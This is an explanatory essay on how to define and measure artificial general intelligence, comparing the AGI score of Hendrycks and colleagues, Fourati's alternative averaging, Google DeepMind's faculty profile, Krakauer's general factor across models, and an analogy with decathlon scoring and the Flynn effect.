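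The testers measure induction, the discovery of a hidden rule, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. They keep their puzzles private and present them both as pictures and in words. In each format, an AI gets nothing for a score below the human median, 1 per cent for a score between the median and the 90th percentile, and 2 per cent for anything higher. Another task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, requires the AI to sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. The AI is told only whether each choice was right, and it earns 1 per cent if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total.

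Some of the test questions deliberately have no answer, so that an AI cannot succeed by always producing one. After showing *Star Wars*, a tester may ask what midi-chlorian count Ben Kenobi gives for Darth Vader. The correct reply is that nobody mentions it in the film.

GPT-5's weakest ability was long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. Both models also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are invented facts presented as true. They earned speed points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for the other seven speed tasks, such as reaction time and moving a pointer.

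Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such weaknesses with workarounds they call "capability contortions". For instance, a programmer may give a model an entire codebase to read at the start of every session because it remembers nothing from the last one. The researchers argue that this is expensive and fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience.

These scores are now out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the scores in the 2025 paper. The AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence in September 2026 and found several proposed dimensions on which nobody had directly evaluated it.

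GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later progress there could not raise the total. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, would add nothing.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) described AI as already halfway to AGI and expected the rest to come mostly from ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, a co-author of the AGI score, gave a 50 per cent chance that a system would score at least 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. However, a system could score 95 per cent with full marks on nine abilities and only half marks on long-term memory storage.

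### The dispute over averaging

Because the AGI score is a sum, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence does not work this way. In people, he argues, reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on lasting memory. Engineers likewise find that the weakest part of a complex system can limit the whole. He therefore wants a measure that rewards competence in every ability and penalises gaps.

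His tool is the generalised mean. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, mathematicians define it as the geometric mean, the nth root of all n scores multiplied together. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

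A system that scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81 per cent. Its geometric mean is zero, because any product that includes a zero is zero. The generalised mean, whose exponent p is 1 for the arithmetic mean and 0 for the geometric mean, gives about 73 per cent at p = 0.5 and about 31 per cent at p = 0.1. A system that scored 81 per cent on all ten abilities would get 81 per cent on all of these measures.

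Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 rather than picking a single value, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 24. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58 per cent, not 57.) As support, he cites GPT-5's score of roughly 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's original grid puzzles, and GPT-4's score of about 6 per cent on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. If the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had included more easy puzzles, the match would have disappeared without any change in GPT-5.

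A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of 0.000001. In the example above, this raises the mean from zero to about 14 per cent, and a floor of 1 would raise it to 57 per cent. The choice of floor has no practical meaning but greatly affects the score. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 per cent in his results also depends on the floor, since its score for memory storage was zero.

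The two sides are closer than they appear from their numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. They write that a system with a total score of 90 per cent but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The choice of average and the weights also make no difference to what counts as AGI, provided no weight is zero. No ability can score above 100 per cent, so the mean reaches 100 only when all ten abilities do. Averages and weights do matter for measuring a system's progress, and for forecasts such as Khoja's that use a threshold below 100. The definition depends on which abilities are on the list and what earns full marks.

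### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026. They drew on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as on test scores, and arrived at eight basic faculties:

- Perception: taking in and processing information from the senses, or from text
- Generation: producing speech, text, movements or computer commands
- Attention: focusing on what matters for the task
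- Learning: acquiring knowledge and skills
- Memory: keeping and retrieving information over time
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- Metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine these basic ones. Burnell and colleagues treat attention and metacognition as separate faculties, but not mathematics or reading, which account for a fifth of the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues give neither attention nor metacognition its own heading among their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues also leave speed off their list, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to record it for every faculty. Both groups based their lists on research into human cognition, so that research evidently doesn't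 determine a single list.

Under the protocol, testers give an AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty and rank it against a representative sample of adults. They should vary the task format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Testers should also report how uncertain each score is, partly because a model may answer the same question differently the second time.

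The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want it examined further before drawing conclusions.

If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. Human abilities do correlate, which makes such people more common, but if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, the figure would still be only about one in eleven. Most of the adults whose scores set the standard would therefore fail to meet it.

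Burnell and colleagues illustrated their profiles with hypothetical systems. They judged existing benchmarks insufficient for a real evaluation, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They said they were working with academics to fill those gaps.

The two frameworks can also lead to different judgments about a single ability. Suppose the contract-drafting model saves each of the clerk's corrections in a file and reads the file at the start of the next session. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, however it works internally, and they prefer to test it together with its built-in tools. If the file lets the system remember corrections as well as a person does, they have reason to give it credit. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the file another contortion, because they don't think looking things up in a store of documents can replace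 memory integrated with the rest of the system.

Testing an AI raises problems whether or not it is allowed to use tools. Burnell and colleagues concede that if an AI answers history questions by searching the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down.

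### A general factor in language models

Psychologists derived their list of abilities from patterns in human scores, and language models' scores may follow a different pattern. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked for a general factor in the models' scores. He treated each model like a person taking a set of tests, and collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

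He found a general factor, which he calls G, that captured 90 per cent of the variation among the 19 models, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people. In a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82.

Much of the general factor's strength across AI models comes from progress over time. Developers build each generation to improve on the last, so newer models tend to do better on everything. A group of children aged four to sixteen would also show an unusually strong general factor, because the older children would tend to do better on every test. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor (G) accounted for 77 per cent of the variation.

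He finds the fall named in his title when he compares models of roughly the same age. On the five benchmarks, G accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from April to September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92 to 80 per cent over the same two periods and then to 64 per cent for later models, although only four of those later models had complete data.

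Krakauer's explanation is that companies first took the same approach, building larger models and training them on more text, and then began to specialise. Some models began to reason for longer before answering, and others gained tools or extra training in programming. He concludes that AI is developing along more dimensions of ability rather than converging on a single general intelligence.

Samples of seven are too small to establish this. Krakauer's statistical checks confirm a general factor in both periods, but they do not confirm that a second factor had emerged. A test for change over time gave a significant result, though he cautions that the successive values in it share almost all their data. Saturation may also have contributed to the fall, by making chance account for more of the differences between models.

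He also sees evidence that models now gain one ability at the expense of another, but his method almost guarantees the negative correlations he found. After he subtracted G from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. G gives the benchmarks nearly equal weight, so what remains of each model's five scores adds up to about zero, and any positive remainders must be offset by negative ones. With five benchmarks, this effect alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

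Even a reliable estimate of G would not show whether any model is AGI, because G describes a population of models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, and a test on which every model scores zero cannot correlate with anything. G could therefore be very strong even if every model lacked an ability that almost every adult has. G can also fall while all models improve, if one company's model pulls ahead in programming and another's in science.

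Krakauer also discusses a larger 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that captured about 66 per cent of the variation. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems.

### Whether human tests work on machines

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on Raven's matrices will probably do well on many other tests too. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for AI. They give on-the-spot reasoning a weight of 10 per cent, the same as every other ability, because they do not know how much each one matters in a machine. Equal weighting is sensible given that uncertainty, but psychologists' evidence about people no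 longer supports it.

As Aguilera Briones notes, standardised procedures allow different testers to repeat a test in the same way, but do not show that the test measures the same property in a machine as in a person. For instance, a person who repeats a long list of digits backwards has to hold them in mind, whereas a language model can usually consult the whole list as it answers.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study that compared language models' scores on psychological tests designed for people with the models' behaviour on matching tasks. The two ways of ranking the models did not agree. For sexism and racism the rankings ran in opposite directions, although the test scores had been moderately consistent when the researchers varied the wording. Sexism and racism are not cognitive abilities, so this result does not discredit memory tests, but it shows that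 a fairly consistent score can still be a poor predictor of a model's behaviour.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their definition depends less on such inferences because it covers many tasks directly. An AI that recalls yesterday's conversation has shown that it can do so, whatever that implies about its other abilities. This reply is good for the tasks on their list but less convincing for the many tasks left out, and a claim of general intelligence is partly a claim about those.

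### Which people, which culture and which abilities

The requirements for full marks on the AGI score include competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus, and top exam grades in at least two sciences. Many successful lawyers would not meet them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

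Their own sample of adults with a secondary education avoids that problem but raises another. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that for most jobs, employers look for specialists rather than hiring people at random. Google DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework used skilled people as its standard.

The AGI score also reflects a particular culture. The sample questions are in English, and they include naming the president of the United States and supplying the next word of "White Christmas". Hendrycks and colleagues admit this and suggest adapting the tests for other languages and cultures. That would be harder than translating them, because someone would have to decide what a well-educated person in Lagos or Osaka should know, and whether a model has to meet one country's standard or all of them.

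Researchers who agree on the CHC model also disagree about which abilities to count. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) both use the model to score how general an AI system is. Both include a sensory and motor domain but leave memory and speed to a separate measure of performance. GPT-5's worst result under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme was its failure to store new memories, which would not directly lower its generality score in either of the 2026 papers.

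### Fixed abilities and changing tests

Hendrycks and colleagues take a middle position between definition and measurement. They fix the abilities and describe the tasks for each, but let testers use the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a high score on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can do well on a dataset without mastering the task behind it. If models reach the top of a benchmark's scale or its answers leak into training data, testers can replace it without changing the definition. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, had earlier preferred batteries of tests to single feats such as making coffee, partly because researchers could revise the batteries as their understanding improved.

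This flexibility makes scores harder to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade systems and publish their own estimates. Suppose one tester gives a model 7 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, and three years later another tester, using harder puzzles, gives a newer model 6 per cent. Testers could tell whether reasoning had got worse only by giving both models the same puzzles or working out how much harder the new ones were. Changing the difficulty of the tests can also change which systems reach the 100 per cent threshold.

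Burnell and colleagues also leave their list of abilities open. They call it a starting point and expect AI systems to develop capabilities that do not fit it. They note that some machines already perceive their surroundings by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Hendrycks and colleagues can keep their list fixed because they tie it to human beings. But human performance also changes. Average scores on intelligence tests rose during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so even a standard based on "a well-educated adult" may need to specify the year.

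## Does intelligence change over time as athletic ability does?

One argument against a fixed definition of AGI is that intelligence may change over time as athletic ability does. The men who ran the Olympic 100 metres final in 1912 would not reach the final today, and none of them could have practised skateboarding, which became an Olympic sport in 2021, yet people still compare athletes with some confidence. If the same is true of intelligence, researchers might do better to agree on tests for AGI than to keep looking for a lasting definition.

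### The athletic argument

The argument has six steps:

1. Athletic ability is real, and people can compare athletes.
2. It changes in degree, as athletes break records, and in kind, as they take up new events and techniques.
3. Therefore no fixed definition captures it.
4. Contests with agreed rules measure it anyway.
5. Intelligence is like athletic ability in these respects.
6. Therefore researchers should measure AGI by agreed tests, and should expect to change the tests.

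This version is a reconstruction, because no single author seems to have published all six steps, though several have published some of them. James Flynn, a New Zealand professor known for his work on rising IQ scores, came closest. In Cato Unbound's *Measuring Two Different Things* (2007), he wrote that "cognition itself is evolving to meet new demands". He compared minds to cars, which have changed since the Model T Ford because people now expect more from them than transport. He contrasted minds with a baseball bat, which stays the same while pitchers invent the curve ball.

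In *What is intelligence?*, Vastola (2025) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of an "athletic quotient". Tegmark asks how people would react to a claim that one number could rank Olympians, with the highest scorer winning gold in every sport. Vastola adds that someone strong enough to deadlift 500 kilograms is probably too bulky to win at gymnastics. In *I-athlon*, Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016) proposed a series of tests for AI modelled on the decathlon.

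This does little to support the claim that a changing ability cannot have a fixed definition. Tegmark defined intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals" just before he used the athletic quotient to show that there are many ways of being intelligent. Flynn was explaining trends in human test scores, not discussing AGI.

### Physical fitness and human limits

Chollet also compares intelligence with sport in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, but his point is about scope. He suggests that people trying to measure physical fitness rigorously would set a variety of tests, such as a 100-metre run, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws. Those who did well on one test would tend to do well on the others, so a statistician would find a general factor like the g factor in mental tests. Experts would probably still argue about the underlying abilities, for example whether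 being "tall and lean" is one ability or tallness is a separate factor.

This general factor would cover only a human range of physical tasks. Even a very fit person could not function on the surface of Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Still, Chollet finds it remarkable how much human bodies can do outside the conditions in which they evolved. Roughly speaking, they evolved for running on the East African savanna, yet people use them to climb Everest and play basketball.

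He thinks the same is true of the mind. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a flat map, a task that resembles finding one's way on foot. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always choosing the farthest point next. They can also solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they do much worse in three and effectively cannot solve them in four.

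Chollet concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree within a chosen scope of tasks, and that AI is therefore an "open-ended endeavour". This fits the athletic argument's conclusion, but Chollet's reasoning does not depend on change. Human bodies would be unfit for Venus even if athletic records stayed the same. He still defines intelligence, using a formula for skill-acquisition efficiency that is meant to apply once somebody has chosen the scope.

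### Scoring the decathlon

The decathlon shows how a contest can measure a broad ability that nobody has defined exactly. Athletes compete in ten events over two days. *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance* (Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues, 2026) says that many people consider the decathlon the ultimate test of athletic ability because it covers sprinting, jumping, throwing and endurance.

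To get a total, officials have to add seconds to metres. They use one formula for running and another for jumping and throwing:

- Running: points = A × (B − T)^C, where T is the time in seconds
- Jumping and throwing: points = A × (M − B)^C, where M is the height or distance, in centimetres for jumps and metres for throws

B is the performance that earns no points, and A and C control how fast the points rise from there. Officials ignore any fraction of a point. The table lists the official constants from the 1985 scoring tables and the performances of the British athlete Daley Thompson when he won the 1984 Olympic decathlon.

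| Event | A | B | C | Thompson in 1984 | Points on 1985 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 25.4347 | 18 | 1.81 | 10.44 s | 989 |
| Long jump | 0.14354 | 220 | 1.4 | 8.01 m | 1,063 |
| Shot put | 51.39 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 15.72 m | 834 |
| High jump | 0.8465 | 75 | 1.42 | 2.03 m | 831 |
| 400 m | 1.53775 | 82 | 1.81 | 46.97 s | 960 |
| 110 m hurdles | 5.74352 | 28.5 | 1.92 | 14.33 s | 932 |
| Discus | 12.91 | 4 | 1.1 | 46.56 m | 799 |
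| Pole vault | 0.2797 | 100 | 1.35 | 5.00 m | 910 |
| Javelin | 10.14 | 7 | 1.08 | 65.24 m | 817 |
| 1,500 m | 0.03768 | 480 | 1.85 | 4 min 35.00 s | 712 |
| **Total** | | | | | **8,847** |

An athlete who runs 100 metres in 10.50 seconds earns 25.4347 × (18 − 10.50)^1.81, or 975 points. A long jump of 7.00 metres earns 0.14354 × (700 − 220)^1.4, or 814 points, which is 161 fewer than the sprint.

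Because C is greater than 1, the same improvement earns a better athlete more points. Cutting a tenth of a second from a time of 10.50 seconds earns 24 points, but cutting it from 12.50 earns only 18. Athletics officials agreed on this way of converting between sprints and jumps, and physics does not determine any of its values.

Revisions to the decathlon scoring tables have also changed how athletes compare. At the 1984 Olympics, Thompson scored 8,797 points on the tables then in force, one short of the world record held by Jürgen Hingsen of West Germany. Officials later re-examined the photograph of the hurdles finish and gave Thompson another point, which tied the record. The 1985 tables gave Thompson 8,847 points and Hingsen 8,832 for the same performances, putting Thompson ahead by 15 points.

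Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a similar problem, since the choice of reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. In the decathlon, though, the effect was small, as fifteen points is less than 0.2 per cent of either man's total. Any sensible table would put both men far ahead of a typical club athlete. The decathlon therefore measures large differences well, but the ranking of very close competitors depends on the scoring convention.

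The decathlon's scoring has changed to reflect advances in performance, as Adams and colleagues note, but its ten events have been the same since 1912. Athletes have nonetheless adopted fundamentally different techniques within those events. Elite high jumpers mostly crossed the bar face down or sideways until Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic title by going over backwards, and his technique soon replaced the others. Officials did not have to redesign the event, because it measured the height an athlete cleared and left the technique largely open. A test that specifies a result can therefore still work when people find a new way to achieve it.

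### Rising IQ scores

In *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, a 2006 lecture at Cambridge, Flynn used an imaginary history of the decathlon to explain how intelligence could change. In this history, the public becomes obsessed with the 100 metres. Over 30 years, the average sprint performance improves by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's results vary), the hurdles improve by half as much, and the high jump does not improve at all. Coaches would not find this strange, because speed helps between hurdles, but a high jumper who runs up too fast cannot turn the extra speed into height.

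A statistician who looked only at the athletes of one year would miss the change. The best athletes would still beat average ones at all ten events, so a general factor would appear both before and after the 30 years. Flynn argued that mental abilities have followed the same pattern. A general factor describes how abilities correlate among people at one time, but it does not predict which abilities will improve.

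His evidence comes from the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. In Cato Unbound's *The Significance of the Flynn Effect* (2007), the psychologist Stephen Ceci puts the rise at about 0.3 points a year in nearly 30 countries. It went largely unnoticed because of how test publishers set the scale. According to American Scientist, they give a test to a reference sample and convert the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. They periodically repeat this with a new sample, which is called re-norming. If the new sample would average 106 on the old scale, the publishers reset that performance to 100, and the gain disappears from the scores.

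Decathlon tables, by contrast, give the same points for the same performance until officials replace the tables. If officials re-normed the decathlon as publishers re-norm IQ tests, the average competitor would always get the same score, however much everybody improved. To see a rise in IQ, researchers have to give people an old test and mark it by the old norms.

Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained 17.6 points on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), but the gains on its subtests differed greatly. The table shows some of Flynn's figures. The last column converts each gain into a rank, on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

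| Subtest | What the child has to do | Gain, 1947–2002 (IQ points) | Percentile of the average 1947 child among children of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Answer questions of general knowledge | 2.2 | 44th |
| Arithmetic | Solve sums posed in words | 2.3 | 44th |
| Vocabulary | Define words | 4.4 | 38th |
| Comprehension | Explain everyday practices | 11.0 | 23rd |
| Block Design | Copy a pattern with blocks | 15.9 | 14th |
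| Coding | Match symbols to a key at speed | 18.0 | 12th |
| Similarities | State what two things have in common | 23.9 | 6th |
| **Whole test** | | **17.6** | **12th** |

Between 1947 and 2002, children's average scores hardly changed on the Arithmetic test but rose by more than one and a half standard deviations on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common. The average child of 1947 would therefore have been close to average at Arithmetic in 2002 but near the bottom at Similarities. Yet both tests correlate strongly with general intelligence among children of the same generation.

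### The dispute over the Flynn effect

If IQ measures intelligence on the same scale across generations, the gains lead to absurd conclusions. Projected back to 1900, they imply an average IQ between 50 and 70 by modern norms, low enough for a psychologist today to suspect an intellectual disability in most people. Flynn's father, born in 1885, taught him to keep score at baseball and spoke as if almost every boy had been able to do it.

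Flynn accepts that people becoming used to taking tests explains only a small part of the early gains. Practice adds a few points at first and then very little, but American scores rose steadily from at least 1932, before testing was common, and kept rising after it became less popular. In the Netherlands, the gains grew larger each decade from 1952 to 1982.

Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who defends the importance of g, accepts that scores rose but disputes Flynn's interpretation. In *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (Cato Unbound, 2007), she objects that he takes IQ scores at face value, something she says intelligence researchers do not do. According to Flynn's reply, she suggested that the gains might belong to a narrower factor beneath g. He answered that a 2004 analysis by Wicherts and colleagues found that the gains did not fit the verbal, spatial or memory factors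 either.

The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan doubts that new skills amount to more intelligence. He tells Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which almost nobody could do a few hundred years ago, but that they are not necessarily more intelligent than adults of the past. People have accumulated knowledge and now teach less about growing food and more about computation.

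Flynn holds a similar view. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether IQ gains are intelligence gains, because the question assumes that all mental skills must rise together or not at all. Some skills have even declined. Between 1975 and 2003, British schoolchildren's scores fell by 0.8 standard deviations on tasks that require an understanding of volume and heaviness. By 2006, IQ gains had also stopped in Scandinavia. A population's average ability can fall as well as rise, unlike a sports record, which stands until somebody beats it.

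Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed a mechanism that also starts from sport. Television gave basketball a mass audience, which drew in more players and raised the standard. At first, players who could shoot with either hand stood out, but soon everybody had to do it, and players had to pass with either hand to stand out. Each rise in the average pushed individuals to improve further. Schooling may have worked similarly, because once most people had a high-school diploma, those who wanted to get ahead needed a degree.

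Good evidence shows that particular mental skills changed by different amounts. It does not settle how much intelligence as a whole changed, because that depends on how much weight each skill is given. The WISC's designers chose those weights, much as athletics officials chose the constants used to score the decathlon.

### Luria's interviews

Rising scores on the same test are a change in degree. The best candidate for a change in kind comes from interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with villagers in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Many of the villagers had never been to school. Flynn retells some of these interviews from a 1979 book by the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike.

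In one interview, the interviewer said that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears are there. The villager replied that the only bears he knew were black, and that he did not speak about things he had never seen. In another, the interviewer told a villager that there are no camels in Germany and asked whether a particular German city had any. The villager thought that a large city ought to have some. When the interviewer repeated that there were none in the whole country, the villager suggested that perhaps the city was too small to have room for them.

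Luria found that people with even a little schooling were much more willing to reason from such premises. Modern education and science depend on this skill. If a population went from hardly using it to using it every day, that would be a change in kind. Flynn calls the wider shift "nothing less than a liberation of the human mind".

Flynn also thinks it explains much of the rise on the Similarities subtest. An American child in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals, but schools in 1900 had barely begun to teach this kind of classification. For "liberty and justice", an older edition gave two points for "both are ideals" and none for saying that both are what people have in America. Flynn estimates that children who looked for practical connections could earn at most about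 half marks, and that the average child of 1900 would have scored an IQ of about 70 on this subtest by modern norms.

But the villagers' answers do not show that they were unable to reason. Flynn points out that people in such societies constantly use logic about familiar things, reasoning for example that a dog will be good for hunting because it is a basset hound and basset hounds are good for hunting. He also agrees with the villagers that logic alone cannot establish what colour the bears are. They may have had the ability and seen no point in using it on a stranger's unsupported claims. On this interpretation, schooling was like Fosbury's jump, which gave athletes a new technique without changing their bodies. Schools also arrived along with collective farms and new kinds of work, so the interviews cannot isolate the effect of schooling.

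### Whether change rules out a fixed definition

Changes in degree do not make a definition impossible. The first official world record for the men's 100 metres was 10.6 seconds, in 1912, and Usain Bolt ran 9.58 in 2009. Because the distance and the second stayed the same, we know that Bolt was faster. Researchers likewise found the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over generations, by keeping old tests and old norms. Flynn himself relies on standards that hold across generations when he says that somebody with a vocabulary of 500 words could no more have read a serious novel in 1900 than now. A defender of the athletic argument can concede this and argue from changes in kind instead.

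The definition could also allow for this change. "The richest tenth of households" keeps its meaning although the households in it change every year. Similarly, AGI could mean a system that at least matches the median adult of a stated year and country on the mental tasks such adults commonly perform. The protocol of Burnell and colleagues could be used to make the comparison.

A machine that exactly matched the average American child of 1947 on the WISC would have fallen to the 12th percentile by 2002 without getting any worse. Under this definition, people would therefore have to either keep the original year permanently or accept that a machine can stop being AGI because human beings have improved. A comparison with humans can be exact if it specifies the population, the year and the tasks, although *The Relativity of AGI* dismisses "human-level" intelligence as "a sociological comparison"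 and not a criterion for a definition.

The defender can reply that naming the tasks is the hard part. A list from 1900 might have included judging a horse and left out sorting animals into scientific classes. The phrase "the mental tasks that adults commonly perform" leaves open which tasks to test this year and how to weight them, so somebody has to decide. This is a good reason to have agreed tests, but those tests would apply a fixed definition rather than replace it.

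The athletic argument also assumes that a definition must be exact. "Athletic ability is the ability to do well at demanding physical tasks" is vague, but it was as true in 1912 as it is now, and it covers skateboarding. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a similar approach to AGI by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues. They accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but hold that people can recognise clear cases, such as that humans have it and a pocket calculator doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise defines general intelligence loosely, as the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any way of reducing this to one number would be arbitrary.

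A vague definition is little help with disputed cases. People who agree that a calculator is not AGI can still disagree about the forgetful contract-drafting model. The defender can say that only a test with a stated scoring rule will settle such a case in a way that others can check, and that is true if somebody needs a yes or no. But it shows only that a fixed definition of athletic ability or intelligence is likely to be vague, not that one is impossible, which was the argument's conclusion.

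A deeper difference is that people choose the goals of a sport. How long a long jumper's run-up should be depends only on the rules and on what suits the athletes. Intelligence may depend more on facts that no committee controls. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two game-playing programs. Deep Blue could play chess but not even draughts. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go, also set new standards in chess and did very well at Atari video games. The second method would be more general even if all researchers agreed to test only chess.

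On this view, researchers may revise a definition because they have learned more about something that has not changed. Chen uses Carnap's example of the word "fish", which once covered whales and dolphins. Zoologists narrowed it after they learned more about these animals, though the animals were the same as before. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) count it as a virtue if a test does not have to change "due to changing technology and knowledge". If intelligence has a nature that research can discover, frequent changes to the tests may just mean that researchers have not discovered it yet.

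The defender can answer that sport depends on facts too, since officials choose which facts to score but can't change how fast someone runs. AlphaGo's successor is easy to compare with Deep Blue because it could do what Deep Blue did and more. Comparison is harder when each of two systems can do something the other cannot. The blog post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* argues that a language model and a self-driving car are too different for "which is smarter?" to be a good question. To rank them, somebody would have to decide how much driving counts compared with writing, in addition to knowing what each system can do.

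The same post raises a problem for the comparison with sport by attributing much of the g factor to the roughly similar structure of human minds, which AI systems need not share. The decathlon is likewise designed for human bodies. A motorcycle that covered 100 metres in 4.5 seconds, 400 metres in 10 and 1,500 metres in 25 would earn 2,827, 3,537 and 3,114 points. Although it could not jump or throw, its total of 9,478 would beat Kevin Mayer's 2018 world record of 9,126.

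Sport avoids this by admitting only people, but a test for AGI has to admit machines. The defender can reply that the tests must therefore change. After the motorcycle's victory, officials could cap the points for each event or require a minimum in all ten. But they would be changing the rules because the winner was plainly not a great all-round athlete. To recognize that, they would need at least a rough idea of athletic ability that didn't depend on the contest.

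## Does the disagreement show that AGI has no fixed meaning?

People's rough ideas of AGI lead them to opposite verdicts on the same system, whereas a rough idea of athletic ability is enough to show that a motorcycle should not win the decathlon. Some researchers think the term is merely vague. Others think that people disagree about it because their values differ, that it is incoherent because no intelligence is general, or that it reduces many separate abilities to one scale. Only some of these explanations would rule out a fixed meaning. An incoherent term has never had a meaning, but a vague word such as "adult" can mean the same thing for centuries.

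### A fuzzy concept

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, existing AI systems each did one thing, such as filtering spam, and none met anyone's definition of AGI. The term gave listeners roughly the right idea, and it hardly mattered which definition they had in mind. Toner thinks today's best systems satisfy some definitions but fall well short of others. One person may now use "AGI" to mean a model that already exists, while another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans.

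A destination can become ambiguous in the same way. Someone driving from New York to the San Francisco Bay Area can start by heading west, but on reaching Oakland needs to know whether to go on to San Francisco or San Jose.

Toner's explanation depends on AI's abilities being uneven. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and few people would have cared which it met first. The contract-drafting model described earlier plausibly meets a definition based on office work but fails one based on adult memory, and years could pass before a model meets both.

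This explains why the argument has grown as AI has improved, even though better evidence often narrows a dispute. It is no reason to think that the meaning of "AGI" has changed, because in Toner's picture only the machines have moved, not the cloud. She also accepts that fuzzy concepts such as love, life, justice and freedom can be useful. Biologists make progress in studying life while disagreeing about whether viruses are alive.

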